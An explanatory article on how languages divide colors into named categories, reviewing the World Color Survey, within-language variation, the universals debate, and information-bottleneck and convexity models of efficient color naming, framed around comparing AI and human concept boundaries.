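# Do AI concept boundaries match human ones? Evidence from color naming

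## How people name colors, and how languages differ

Color naming uses words to divide a continuous range of colors into categories. People can tell apart more than a million colors (reviewed in Lindsey and Brown, 2021), yet no language has more than about a dozen basic color terms, so each term covers many colors. Basic terms are short, widely shared words such as "red", unlike "crimson", which names a kind of red. Languages differ in how many basic terms they have and in where the boundaries between those terms fall.

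AI models do not always name colors the way people do. If a model says "blue" where a speaker says "green", which of them has the boundary wrong depends on whose naming is the standard. Another speaker of the same language might agree with the model. In many languages a single word covers both colors, so this disagreement could not arise.

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a model, organize the same items in the same way. Color is convenient for testing it because researchers can specify a color exactly, and because fieldworkers have recorded where speakers of more than a hundred languages put the boundaries between color names.

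### The naming task

Most of the cross-language evidence comes from studies using a standard grid of 330 chips, which are small color samples made by the Munsell company. The Munsell system specifies each color by its hue, lightness and saturation. Of the 330 chips, 320 cover 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each at the highest saturation available, and the other ten run from black through gray to white. When the colored chips are laid out flat, hue varies from left to right and lightness from top to bottom. Because hue is circular, the leftmost and rightmost columns are neighbors.

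Kay and Cook (2015) describe the procedure in *World Color Survey*. A fieldworker shows a speaker the 330 chips one at a time, in a fixed scrambled order, and asks for a short name for each. The fieldworker uses the answers to work out which words are basic terms. The speaker then looks at the whole grid and points to the best example or examples of each basic term, which are its focal colors. Focal colors and boundaries are different measurements, and two people can pick the same chip as the best green while disagreeing about where green stops.

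If 25 speakers take part, each chip gets 25 names. The share of speakers who use the word $w$ for the chip $c$ estimates the probability $P(w|c)$, and the full table of these shares is the language's naming system. A mode map simplifies this table by showing only the most common name for each chip. Category boundaries are the lines on the map where the most common name changes.

The mode map leaves out how much speakers disagree. In an invented example, 25 speakers name three neighboring chips between green and blue. The first chip is called green by 23 of them, the second by 13, and the third by 4, and the rest say blue. The mode map puts the boundary between the second and third chips. If one of the 13 had said blue, the boundary would have moved a whole column. A model that calls the second chip blue disagrees with the map but agrees with 12 of the 25 speakers, so its answer is much less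 clearly an error than calling the first chip blue, which only 2 speakers did.

Between two neighboring color categories, the probability that a color belongs to each one changes gradually, so any sharp boundary is a convention. *Determinants of Colour Constancy and the Blue Bias*, an experimental study of color perception, places the boundary at the hue that is equally likely to fall into either category. *The color communication game*, which tested English and Somali speakers, instead reports the consensus for each color, the fraction of people who use its most common name.

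The width of the gradient also varies from color to color. Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, asked 92 people at a university in Kazakhstan to name 18 shades of red, yellow and green in whatever words they liked, in Kazakh, Russian or English. Their answers matched the expected category about 66% of the time for green shades, 46% for red and 39% for yellow. The figure for green is probably too low, because the scoring treated "salad", a lettuce green with its own everyday word in Russian, as a separate category, and it made up 12% of the answers. As one would expect, pale and muddy colors produced the most disagreement, with 74% of answers matching the expected category for the most saturated shades and only 25% for the least.

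Comparing the positions of two boundaries or two category centers also requires a distance that reflects how different colors look. Munsell coordinates do not provide one, so counting chips on the grid is not enough. Researchers usually convert the chips to CIELAB, a three-dimensional space designed for this purpose. One coordinate, $L^*$, is lightness. The other two, $a^*$ and $b^*$, form a plane in which the angle gives the hue and the distance from the center gives the saturation. The straight-line distance between two points in CIELAB roughly matches how different the colors look.

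### What languages share

The modern study of color naming starts with Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 book *Basic Color Terms*. They interviewed speakers of 20 languages to establish the basic terms in each. For each term, speakers then marked every chip it could name on a grid of color chips and picked the best examples. Berlin and Kay concluded that all languages draw their basic terms from the same eleven categories: black, white, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and gray. They also concluded that languages acquire the terms in a partly fixed order. A language with two terms has one for black and one for white, and the next term is for red. Green and yellow follow in either order, then blue, then brown, and then the remaining four.

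Anthropologists immediately criticized the sample, with good reason. Seventeen of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies. For most languages, Berlin and Kay tested a single speaker in the San Francisco Bay Area, and every speaker also knew English. Similar answers might therefore reflect shared exposure to English more than anything universal about people.

In response, linguist-missionaries of SIL International began collecting naming data for the World Color Survey (WCS) in the late 1970s, working in the places where people spoke the languages. They covered 110 unwritten languages from 45 families, with an average of 24 speakers per language, and looked for monolingual speakers where they could. They dropped the preliminary interview and showed the chips one at a time, so that speakers could not divide up the whole grid at a glance.

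The survey found much more variety than the original 20 languages had suggested. Most WCS languages use one word for green and blue, and almost none has separate words for pink and orange. Researchers could not easily tell by eye whether the languages still shared a common pattern, because people readily see clusters in randomly scattered points. *Resolving the question of color naming universals* (Kay and Regier, 2003) used a statistical test instead.

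They first reduced each color term to a point. For every speaker they took the average position, in CIELAB, of all the chips that the speaker gave that name. They averaged those positions across speakers to get the term's centroid and moved it to the most similar chip on the grid. Then they measured how scattered the terms were across languages. For each term $c$ in each language $l$, they found the nearest term $c^*$ in every other language $l^*$ and added up all the distances:

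$$D = \sum_{l,\,l^*} \; \sum_{c \in l} \; \min_{c^* \in l^*} \text{distance}(c, c^*)$$

A low $D$ means that terms from different languages fall close together. To find out what chance would produce, Kay and Regier made 1,000 data sets by rotating each language's centroids together around the hue circle, using a different random angle for each language. This preserved the spacing within each language but destroyed any match between languages. The real languages had a lower $D$ than all 1,000 rotated data sets.

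A similar test compared the WCS with Berlin and Kay's 20 languages, and again the real WCS data lay closer to the Berlin and Kay data than any of the 1,000 rotated versions did. The result held after Kay and Regier removed the three unwritten languages from the older sample. They also counted how many individual WCS speakers' centroids fell on each chip. The eleven chips at the centers of the English terms averaged 153 centroids each, compared with 61 for the other 319 chips.

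These tests decisively rule out the idea that languages place their categories at random. They are weaker evidence about boundaries, because a centroid is a category's center, and two categories can share a center while one is much wider than the other. Kay and Regier acknowledge that boundaries can vary significantly between languages. A 2006 analysis by Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown, vision scientists at Ohio State University, provides better evidence on boundaries by grouping individual speakers according to their naming patterns. As Kay and Cook summarize it, WCS languages often have fewer boundaries than English, but the boundaries they do have tend strongly to fall in the same places. Focal colors cluster more tightly across languages than centroids do.

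### Differences inside a single language

Speakers of the same language don't all draw color boundaries in the same place, so phrases like "the Russian boundary" or "the English boundary" are simplifications. Lindsey and Brown (2009), in *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity*, analyzed the answers of 2,367 WCS speakers individually and found that nearly everyone's naming fell into one of three to six recurring patterns, called motifs. Each motif divides up the whole grid using some subset of the eleven categories. The same motifs appear in unrelated languages around the world, and most languages contain several.

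These findings give some support to both sides of the old argument. The small number of motifs suggests common constraints on how people name colors, while the mixture of motifs within languages shows that a speaker's culture does not determine which one they use. The mixture also makes it hard to justify a single answer key per language. If half of a community separates green from blue and half does not, the community's mode map may be a blend that few of its members use.

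English has motifs too. Lindsey and Brown (2014), in *The color lexicon of American English*, asked 51 Americans to name the 330 chips with any single word they liked, and got 122 different words. A cluster analysis grouped these into 20 categories, the eleven basic ones and nine others. The speakers followed two motifs, the green-blue one familiar from the WCS and one not reported before, which put teal between green and blue. Speakers who followed the new motif also agreed well on peach, lavender and maroon. Women used more words than men and were more likely to follow the new motif.

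The same 51 people also named the chips using only the eleven basic terms. Most of the chips they had given other names, such as "teal", lay at the boundaries between basic categories, where people agreed least. The instructions therefore partly determine where the boundaries fall. When people can't say "teal", for example, its separate boundaries with green and blue are replaced by a single boundary between green and blue, somewhere in the middle of the colors they would otherwise call teal.

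The free and restricted versions of these English data have become the usual benchmark for language models. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* compared them with new answers collected online from English speakers. Agreement was 0.73 for restricted naming and 0.75 for free naming on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. Two samples of English speakers therefore differ somewhat even on the same task, and a model that scored 0.75 against one sample would match it about as well as other people do.

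### Russian blues, green-blue words and Himba

Russian has no general word for blue. Speakers must choose between "goluboy" for lighter blues and "siniy" for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (2007), Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues tested whether this distinction affects how fast people tell colors apart. Using 20 blues ranging from light to dark, they showed people three squares at a time, one above and two below, and asked which of the lower squares was identical to the upper one. When the two lower colors were similar, Russian speakers took 1,288 milliseconds on average if both colors fell on the same side of their own goluboy/siniy boundary, and 1,164 if they fell on opposite sides. English speakers showed no such advantage.

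The 124-millisecond advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers had to silently rehearse a string of digits during the task, but not when they had to remember a spatial pattern. This suggests that the advantage came from using the color words during the task rather than from a lasting change in vision. Without interference, however, the Russian speakers were less accurate on close colors from different categories (87%) than on close colors from the same category (93%), even though they answered faster. Later researchers have also been cautious. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) revisited the same pair of words in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, and Vanek, Hilton and colleagues object in *Linguistic encoding and blue shade discrimination* that many such studies compare just two languages and test few people.

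At the end of the experiment, Winawer and colleagues asked the Russian speakers to sort the 20 blues into goluboy and siniy, and the English speakers to sort them into light blue and dark blue. The average boundary fell at 8.7 on the 20-step scale for the Russian speakers and 8.6 for the English speakers, though individuals within each group differed by two steps or more. The two groups therefore put the boundary in almost the same place on average, but Russian requires speakers to mark it in ordinary talk and English does not. A model could be right about where the boundary falls and wrong about whether a language requires speakers to mark it, or the reverse.

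Many other languages make fewer distinctions than English. More than half of the 110 WCS languages have a word that covers both green and blue, which linguists call "grue". As a result, Kay and Regier's counts show a peak in the middle of the blue-green region, where English has a boundary. The best example of a grue category need not be in its middle, though. *Yélî Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms* describes a theory that Kay and Chad McDaniel developed in 1978, in which a composite category of this kind can have its focus in green or in blue. A speaker of such a language may therefore pick the same best example as an English speaker, even though their words cover quite different ranges of color.

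Himba, a language of herders in Namibia, is the best-known case in the field studies of Debi Roberson, Jules Davidoff and their colleagues. It has five basic color terms, while English has eleven, and one of the five, "burou", covers both green and blue. A mode map of Himba therefore has far fewer lines than an English one. *Delving Deeper Into Color Space* reports that, in these field studies, Himba and English speakers both found very desaturated colors hard to name and poor examples of the basic categories. The standard grid uses maximally saturated chips, so it mostly leaves those colors out. It can show where one strong color changes to another, but not where a color becomes too desaturated to have a good name. People may well differ there too. Eleanor Rosch's early work with the Dani of New Guinea suggested that they do, since Dani color terms did not extend as far into the unsaturated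 colors as English ones.

### Boundaries that move

The work described so far treats each language as fixed, but *Concepts Are Restructured During Language Contact* (Malik-Moraleda, Mahowald and colleagues, 2023) documents change in Tsimane', the language of a farming and foraging people in lowland Bolivia. Most Tsimane' speakers use two words, "shandyes" and "yụshñus", interchangeably for everything green or blue. Bolivian Spanish separates "verde" (green) from "azul" (dark blue) and "celeste" (light blue). The experiment used 84 Munsell chips and compared 71 people who spoke only Tsimane', 30 who spoke only Spanish, and 30 bilinguals who did the tasks once in each language.

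One measure was how much uncertainty a color word leaves for a listener. For each chip $c$ the researchers computed

$$S(c) = \sum_w P(w|c)\,\log\frac{1}{P(c|w)}$$

which is the average surprise of a listener who hears the speaker's word and then learns which chip the speaker meant. They averaged this over all the chips. The score was 5.16 bits for Tsimane' monolinguals and 3.70 for Spanish monolinguals. In more familiar terms, a Tsimane' word leaves the listener about as uncertain as a choice among 36 equally likely chips would, and a Spanish word about as uncertain as a choice among 13. The bilinguals scored 4.42 when they spoke Tsimane', clearly better than the monolinguals, and 4.02 when they spoke Spanish.

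The most striking change was in the green-blue category. Bilinguals had begun to use "shandyes" for green and "yụshñus" for blue. The researchers measured the split with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is near zero when people choose the same chips for both words and grows as the two sets of chips overlap less. It was 0.10 among Tsimane' monolinguals, 1.18 among bilinguals speaking Tsimane', 6.16 for "verde" and "azul" among bilinguals speaking Spanish, and 10.65 among Spanish monolinguals. The order of these numbers is more reliable than their size, because the measure jumps whenever a chip that some people choose for one word is never chosen for the other.

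The bilinguals adopted a color boundary from Spanish but marked it with Tsimane' words they already had. They did not adopt every Spanish color boundary, since their Tsimane' has no equivalent of the distinction between "azul" and "celeste".

The cause may be the bilinguals' surroundings rather than Spanish itself. All of them lived in the town of San Borja, which is more industrialized than the Tsimane' villages, and people there may have more occasion to talk about color. (A mathematical theory of how naming systems adapt to what people need to communicate also explains much of where boundaries fall.) Either way, the result casts doubt on Berlin and Kay's original data. Those data came from speakers of 20 languages who also knew English, and if a second language can reshape the color words of the first, the 20 languages will look more alike than they are.

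### The dispute over universals

Universalists take this evidence to show that human color vision makes certain colors stand out, and that color categories in languages form around them. Critics have disputed both the pattern and the explanation.

The anthropologist John Lucy argued that the method itself creates the pattern researchers find. In his account, they look at the chips a foreign word names, decide which English color the word most resembles, and then report that the language has a word for that color. Kay and Regier's test addresses this objection fairly well, because researchers can compute distances between centroids without labeling any category "red" or "blue".

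Other critics pointed to particular languages, such as Hanunóo in the Philippines and Zuni in New Mexico, which have color words that also seem to mean something like dryness or freshness. Roberson, Davidoff and Ian Davies studied Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, and found boundaries that differ from comparable English ones. In memory tests, Berinmo speakers were better at telling colors apart across their own boundaries but not across the English ones, and English speakers showed the reverse. Roberson and her colleagues concluded that categories are largely a matter of convention, with only loose limits, such as that one category may not cover unconnected regions of color. Kay and Cook reply that Berinmo fits the general tendencies in a statistical comparison with the WCS, though they add that a small number of other languages, which no critic had brought up, do not. Their finding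 about Berinmo does not undercut the memory results, because a category can have its center in a common place and still have a local boundary that matters to the people who use it.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka raises a more basic objection in *Why there are no ‘colour universals’ in language and thought* (2008). She observes that many languages have no word for "color", and that one cannot ask in them what color a thing is. If so, the survey's central question is foreign to speakers of those languages, and their answers show how they cope with an unfamiliar task as well as how they ordinarily talk. Statistics on the answers cannot settle this objection, but they can show that people given the same task in 110 languages coped with it in similar ways, which still needs explaining.

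Kimberly Jameson (2005), in *Culture and Cognition*, accepts that color lexicons resemble each other but disputes that privileged colors are the cause. If they were, she argues, individuals should agree on which colors are privileged, and they do not. When people with normal color vision pick out a pure hue, such as a green with no trace of blue or yellow, their choices can differ by up to four of the 40 hue steps, a tenth of the hue circle. Jameson also points to people who name colors well without seeing them normally. Dichromats, who lack one of the three usual types of light-sensitive pigment, use color words much as everyone else does. In one experiment, about half of the participants blind from birth arranged color words by similarity in roughly the way sighted people do. Jameson concludes that color language is a shared cultural representation, separate from any one person's perception,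 and that lexicons resemble each other because different societies faced similar pressures and reached similar solutions. *Why GRUE?* uses the same approach, based on the distances between colors, to account for green-blue categories without tying them to specific responses in the visual system.

Individual variation is a serious problem for the strong version of universalism, which holds that a few fixed points in vision explain how people name colors, but less of a problem for the claim that languages resemble each other on average. Kay and Cook cite a comparison in which average focal colors differed slightly between languages, but far less than focal colors differed between speakers of the same language. On that evidence, someone's language is a rather poor guide to exactly which chip they will call the best red.

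The grid itself may also be partly responsible for the pattern. Its chips are as saturated as possible, but the maximum differs by hue, so some chips are far more vivid than others. Witzel (2016), in *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms or an Effect of Saturation?*, raised this problem about a study of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, whose scattered and inconsistent color naming seemed to contain early forms of the universal categories. If people everywhere name vivid chips more readily and agree on them more, a shared pattern could come from the chips. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, replied that the association Witzel found between saturation and naming was interesting but did not change their conclusions. Kay and Regier's rotations have the same problem. They move the categories but not the chips, so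 they cannot distinguish a preference that all people share from a common response to the same vivid chips. A model that names these chips from their appearance could also come close to the human categories only because some chips are more vivid than others.

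## The efficient-communication account of where boundaries fall

Unrelated languages often divide the color grid in similar ways, perhaps because some divisions are more useful than others. A color word helps a listener most when the colors it covers look alike. More words also help, but people have to learn them all and choose between them. The efficient-communication account holds that the world's color vocabularies are good compromises between precision and simplicity, and that they resemble each other because different languages arrived at the same few compromises.

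### Similar colors together, dissimilar colors apart

Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal tested an early version of this idea in *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space* (2007). They converted the CIELAB distance between each pair of chips into a similarity, which is 1 for identical colors and approaches 0 for very different ones. A pair of chips with the same name adds its similarity to the language's score, and a pair with different names adds its dissimilarity:

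$$W = \sum_{\text{same name}} \text{sim}(x,y) \; + \sum_{\text{different names}} \big(1 - \text{sim}(x,y)\big)$$

A language therefore scores well if its words group similar colors and separate dissimilar ones. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* points out that finding the best-scoring division is a known problem in computer science called correlation clustering.

To see whether real languages score well, Regier and his colleagues slid all of a language's categories the same number of columns along the grid, wrapping around at the edge, and recomputed the score. Kay and Regier's earlier test checked whether rotated languages still matched each other. This test instead compares each language's score with those of its rotated copies, which have the same number of categories, with the same shapes on the grid, and differ only in where the boundaries fall.

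The score was usually highest at the language's actual position and tended to fall as the categories moved away from it. Position matters because the chips are unevenly spaced in CIELAB. For example, the most vivid yellows are light and lie far from gray, while the most vivid blues are dark. If the chips formed a perfectly regular shape, rotating the categories would not change the score.

This account has limits. Regier and his colleagues looked for the best-scoring divisions into at most six categories. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, applied the same criterion to eleven, the number in English, and got unsatisfactory results. Results for seven to ten categories were mixed, and Jraissati and Douven suggest that other criteria begin to matter as vocabularies grow. The scoring also treats every chip as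 having exactly one name, and it doesn't explain why a language would have four categories rather than eight.

### The information bottleneck model

*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) addressed the last two problems with a model based on the information bottleneck (IB), a general method for compressing data while keeping what matters about it. In the model, a speaker uses one word to describe a color, and a listener tries to work out which color the speaker has in mind.

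The speaker's idea of a color is slightly fuzzy. For each chip $c$, the speaker's meaning $m_c$ is a probability distribution over colors $u$, a three-dimensional bell curve (a Gaussian) centered on the chip in CIELAB:

$$m_c(u) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u - c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Zaslavsky and her colleagues set $\sigma^2 = 64$, which makes the spread 8 CIELAB units, a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colors apart. The need distribution, $p(m)$, is how often speakers need to express each meaning.

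The speaker chooses the word $w$ with probability $q(w|m)$. For a real language, these probabilities are simply its naming system. The listener knows how speakers use words and how often each color comes up, and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the word to the meanings that could have prompted it. The listener's interpretation is the average of those meanings, weighted by how likely each one is:

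$$\hat m_w(u) = \sum_m q(m|w)\, m(u), \qquad q(m|w) = \frac{q(w|m)\,p(m)}{q(w)}$$

where $q(w)$ is how often speakers use the word overall.

Two quantities describe how good the system is. Its complexity is the information that words carry about the speaker's meaning:

$$I(M;W) = \sum_{m,w} p(m)\,q(w|m)\log_2\frac{q(w|m)}{q(w)}$$

This is zero if one word covers everything, and it rises as the choice of word depends more closely on the exact color. The accuracy $I(W;U)$ is the information that words give the listener about the color itself. If $m_0$ is the listener's distribution over colors before hearing anything, then

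$$I(W;U) = \sum_w q(w) \sum_u \hat m_w(u)\log_2\frac{\hat m_w(u)}{m_0(u)}$$

Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Maximizing accuracy is equivalent to minimizing the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the speaker meant and what the listener understood.

An efficient naming system minimizes

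$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth compared with a bit of complexity. Accuracy never exceeds complexity, because the listener cannot get more information about the color from words than the words carry about the speaker's meaning. So if $\beta$ is 1 or less, the accuracy gained from extra words never outweighs the added complexity, and the best system uses one word for all colors.

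### A worked example with four colors

Suppose that there are only four colors, arranged in a row, and that speakers need each of them equally often. Each meaning is centered on one color and spills over a little onto its neighbors:

- color 1: (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0)
- color 2: (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0)
- color 3: (0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1)
- color 4: (0, 0, 0.2, 0.8)

Before hearing a word, the listener's probabilities for the four colors are the average of these rows, (0.225, 0.275, 0.275, 0.225), which gives 1.99 bits of uncertainty. If one word covers colors 1 and 2 and another covers 3 and 4, hearing the first word changes the probabilities to (0.45, 0.5, 0.05, 0) and leaves 1.23 bits of uncertainty. The second word reduces uncertainty by the same amount by symmetry, so the accuracy is about 0.76 bits. The complexity is 1 bit, because the speaker always uses one of two equally common words.

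If one word instead covers colors 1 and 3 and the other covers 2 and 4, the complexity is still 1 bit, but the first word leaves the listener with probabilities of (0.4, 0.15, 0.4, 0.05), or 1.68 bits of uncertainty, and the accuracy is only about 0.31 bits. The two systems are equally complex, but the earlier one is more accurate because its words cover neighboring colors.

| System | Complexity | Accuracy | $F_\beta$ at $\beta=2$ | $F_\beta$ at $\beta=3$ |
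|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} / {2,3,4} | 0.81 | 0.51 | −0.21 | −0.72 |
| {1,2} / {3,4} | 1 | 0.76 | −0.52 | −1.27 |
| {1,3} / {2,4} | 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.17 | −0.34 | −1.51 |

Lower $F_\beta$ is better, so of these five systems the two-word split in the middle is best at $\beta = 2$, and four separate words are best at $\beta = 3$. In this model, vocabularies differ in size because communities put different weights on accuracy, and a community that puts more weight on it should have more categories.

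All of the systems in the table have sharp boundaries, but the optimal ones usually do not. For a given $\beta$, the best speaker follows

$$q_\beta(w|m) \propto q_\beta(w)\, \exp\big(-\beta\, D[m \,\Vert\, \hat m_w]\big)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the color meant and the listener's interpretation of the word. A color that is about equally far from the interpretations of two words will get each name part of the time. This vagueness costs little accuracy, since neither word describes a borderline color much better than the other, and it reduces complexity, since the choice of word depends less on the exact color. When 13 of 25 speakers say "green" and 12 say "blue", that is roughly what an efficient system would produce near a boundary.

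### How close real languages come to the limit

For each value of $\beta$, some system has the lowest possible $F_\beta$. Plotting the accuracy of these optimal systems against their complexity gives a curve, the efficiency limit. No naming system can lie above it. To measure a language's distance from the limit, Zaslavsky and her colleagues find the value $\beta_l$ at which the language comes closest to optimal and compute

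$$\varepsilon_l = \frac{1}{\beta_l}\big(F_{\beta_l}[q_l] - F^*_{\beta_l}\big)$$

where $q_l$ is the language's naming system and $F^*$ is the lowest possible value. If the language and the optimal system are equally complex, $\varepsilon_l$ is simply the accuracy the language gives up, in bits.

Across the WCS languages and English, the average distance was 0.18 bits. The fitted $\beta_l$ averaged 1.03, so accuracy counts only slightly more than simplicity in these vocabularies. This average is much lower than the threshold in the four-color example, where the middle split beats a single word only above a $\beta$ of about 1.32. A lower $\beta$ can be enough on the real grid because many of its 330 colors are far apart, so a few broad categories can be very informative for their complexity.

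Zaslavsky and her colleagues also repeated the rotation test, with 39 rotated versions of each language. 93% of the languages were closer to the limit than all of their rotated versions, and the rest were closer than most of theirs. So it is unlikely that just any sensible-looking division of the grid would have done as well.

A language could be close to the limit and still look quite different from the optimal system, so they compared the two directly on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). The average difference was 0.18 for the full naming systems and 0.31 for the mode maps. They ran the same comparison with an older measure of efficiency, in which complexity depends only on the number of main color terms. The older measure did much worse on the full naming systems, at 0.47, but almost equally well on the mode maps, at 0.32. The IB model is therefore better mainly at predicting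 how gradually one category gives way to the next, and hardly better at predicting where the boundaries fall on the mode maps.

The model also describes how vocabularies grow. As $\beta$ increases, the optimal system changes little between certain critical values and gains a new category at each one. The new category is weak at first, and people name the colors around it inconsistently. Some languages in the WCS fit this pattern. Agarabi and Dyimini each have six main categories and similar maps, but Dyimini speakers agree on a word for blue, while Agarabi speakers are much less consistent. The model places Agarabi slightly earlier on the curve. New categories appear roughly in the order of Berlin and Kay's sequence.

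Yellow is the main exception. In the model, it is the first category to emerge, before black, white and red. Real languages with few terms have black, white and red as their main categories and no dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and her colleagues suggest that these languages are good but not optimal compromises, since they all lie close to the curve. That is possible, but the theory still gets the categories wrong for the smallest vocabularies, which should be the simplest to explain, even though its efficiency scores look fine.

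### How often people need each color

The need distribution can move boundaries. In the four-color example, suppose colors 1 and 2 each come up nine times as often as color 3 or color 4. A boundary in the middle now gives only 0.33 bits of accuracy, because the listener could already guess the color was probably 1 or 2. A boundary between colors 1 and 2 gives 0.46 bits. It also raises complexity from 0.47 to 0.99 bits, so it is the better choice only if $\beta$ puts enough weight on accuracy.

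No one has recorded how often speakers of most WCS languages talk about each color, so researchers have to estimate need indirectly. In *Color naming across languages reflects color use* (2017), Edward Gibson and colleagues assumed that people talk more about objects than about backgrounds, and counted how often each color appeared in each part of a set of photographs. Objects tended to be warm colors, such as red and yellow, and backgrounds tended to be cool colors. Across languages, color words were also more precise for warm colors, leaving the listener with less uncertainty about which chip the speaker meant. The team concluded that color categories are shaped by how useful colors are, rather than by how much they stand out to the eye.

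In *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) replied that perception could explain both findings. They replaced each language's categories with artificial ones, made by an algorithm that groups nearby chips in CIELAB without regard to need. The artificial categories were also more precise for warm colors. With the photograph-based need distribution, average surprise in the artificial systems correlated at 0.73 with average surprise in the real languages. The photograph-based distribution also correlated with how far each color lies from gray (0.49), so useful objects may tend to have colors that attract attention.

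They did not conclude that need is irrelevant, however. They looked for the need distribution under which a given vocabulary conveys as much information about color as it possibly can. Such a distribution must satisfy

$$p(c) \propto e^{-S(c)}$$

where $S(c)$ is the listener's average surprise for the chip $c$. In other words, the words should be most precise for the colors that people need most. The photograph-based distribution fits this relationship fairly well when combined with real naming data, with a correlation of 0.83. A distribution derived from the artificial categories fits poorly (0.32). Real languages therefore show signs of need beyond what the shape of color space explains. Oddly, though, when Zaslavsky and her colleagues inferred need from the real languages themselves, the advantage for warm colors largely disappeared, and the most needed colors were light and dark.

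The IB model's best results use this last distribution, averaged over languages. Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, object that communities may have different needs, which a single worldwide average cannot capture. They inferred need separately for 130 languages, using only the focal colors and how often speakers used each term. They assumed that a focal color is the center of its category once each color is weighted by need. If the best example of a word is off to one side of the colors the word covers, speakers presumably need the colors on that side more often. For each language, they chose the most even distribution consistent with the focal colors.

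On average across languages, speakers needed some colors, such as bright yellows and reds, up to 36 times as much as others, such as browns and blue-green pastels. The estimates were related to the colors of salient objects, including ripe fruits that primates eat, and the differences between languages were partly related to geography. Twomey and his colleagues predicted how each language divides the grid more accurately with these estimates than by assuming equal need for all colors. They did not use the naming maps to estimate need, so the improvement is meaningful evidence.

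The weak point is the assumption about focal colors, because laboratory studies have found that focal colors differ from category centers. Twomey and his colleagues reply that those studies calculated the centers as if people needed all colors equally. That is a fair reply, but it leaves the assumption without direct support. The three approaches also give different results for which colors people need. The photographs give little weight to black and white, while the averages inferred from naming rank light and dark highest. Counting how often people in a community mention different colors would help settle this.

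### Forty years of change in Nafaanra

Most of the evidence for efficiency comes from comparing languages at a single point in time. *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* (2021) instead follows one language, Nafaanra, spoken in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, over about four decades. It compares the three-term system the WCS recorded in the late 1970s with recent data. Color naming in Nafaanra changed over that period but stayed close to the efficiency limit.

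The study simulated random drift to test whether a language could stay near the limit by luck, either because its categories changed only a little or because they always kept a sensible shape. In the simulation, categories kept their structure but there was no pressure toward efficiency. The observed outcome would have been unlikely under random drift.

This is the most direct evidence that efficiency constrains how color naming changes, but it covers only one language and does not identify where the pressure comes from. The Tsimane' bilinguals showed that speakers can adopt a distinction from another language and express it with their own words. If the other language is already efficient, borrowing its distinctions could keep a vocabulary near the efficiency limit without the community working out a better compromise itself.

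### What depends on the model's assumptions

An obvious worry is that the need distribution was inferred from the same kind of data that the model is supposed to explain. Zaslavsky and her colleagues took two precautions. For their main averages, they tested the model on languages that they had left out when estimating need. They also repeated the analysis with equal need for all colors and with need based on Gibson's photographs. The results were:

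| Need distribution | Distance from the limit (bits) | Difference from optimal system, full naming | Difference from optimal system, mode map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from naming | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Equal for all colors | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Based on photographs | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The finding that languages are close to the limit holds up well when the need distribution changes. The 93% in the rotation test came from a need distribution estimated from all the languages together, and the figure rose to 98% with equal need for every color. But real categories match the optimal ones much less closely without the estimated distribution. The evidence that languages are efficient is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that efficiency predicts where their boundaries fall.

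The model also depends on CIELAB, which only approximates how different two colors look to people. When Zaslavsky and her colleagues switched to CIELUV, another standard color space, the average distance from the limit was 0.14 bits and the match with optimal systems was about as good, though the red category appeared much earlier. This is a fairly mild test, since both spaces describe human color vision and were designed for similar purposes. Changing the fuzziness of the meanings mattered more. With $\sigma^2 = 500$, a value from earlier studies, the difference between real and optimal naming systems rose from 0.18 to 0.31.

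Language could also have influenced the color space, if the people whose judgments shaped it saw colors with different names as more different. Zaslavsky and her colleagues consider a serious bias unlikely, because the same space accounts for languages with very different categories. A space biased toward English, for example, should fit English well but most WCS languages badly.

The selection of chips is harder to dismiss. Real languages are more efficient than their rotated versions because their categories line up with the irregular shape that the chips form in CIELAB, and part of that shape comes from choosing the most saturated chip available for each hue and lightness. The mistaken prediction about yellow also seems to come from the chip selection, since it remains when all colors are equally needed. Some of the languages' apparent efficiency may therefore be due to the choice of chips,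 and a test with less saturated colors would show how much of it is.

### Convexity as a rival explanation

A simpler theory is that color categories are convex, meaning that everything between two members of a category also belongs to it. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that human categories generally have this property, and Gerhard Jäger found that WCS color categories are convex in CIELAB. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik found that convex color categories are easier for a neural network to learn. If learners favor convex categories, that could explain the pattern without a theory of efficient communication.

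To measure convexity, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik take the smallest convex region that contains a category, known as its convex hull, and calculate what share of the chips inside it belong to the category:

$$\text{convexity}(w) = \frac{|w|}{|\text{ConvHull}(w)|}$$

A perfectly convex category scores 1. In the four-color example, {1,2}/{3,4} and {1}/{2,3,4} are both perfectly convex, while {1,3}/{2,4} is not. Convexity rules out the worst two-word system but does not distinguish between the other two, which differ in efficiency.

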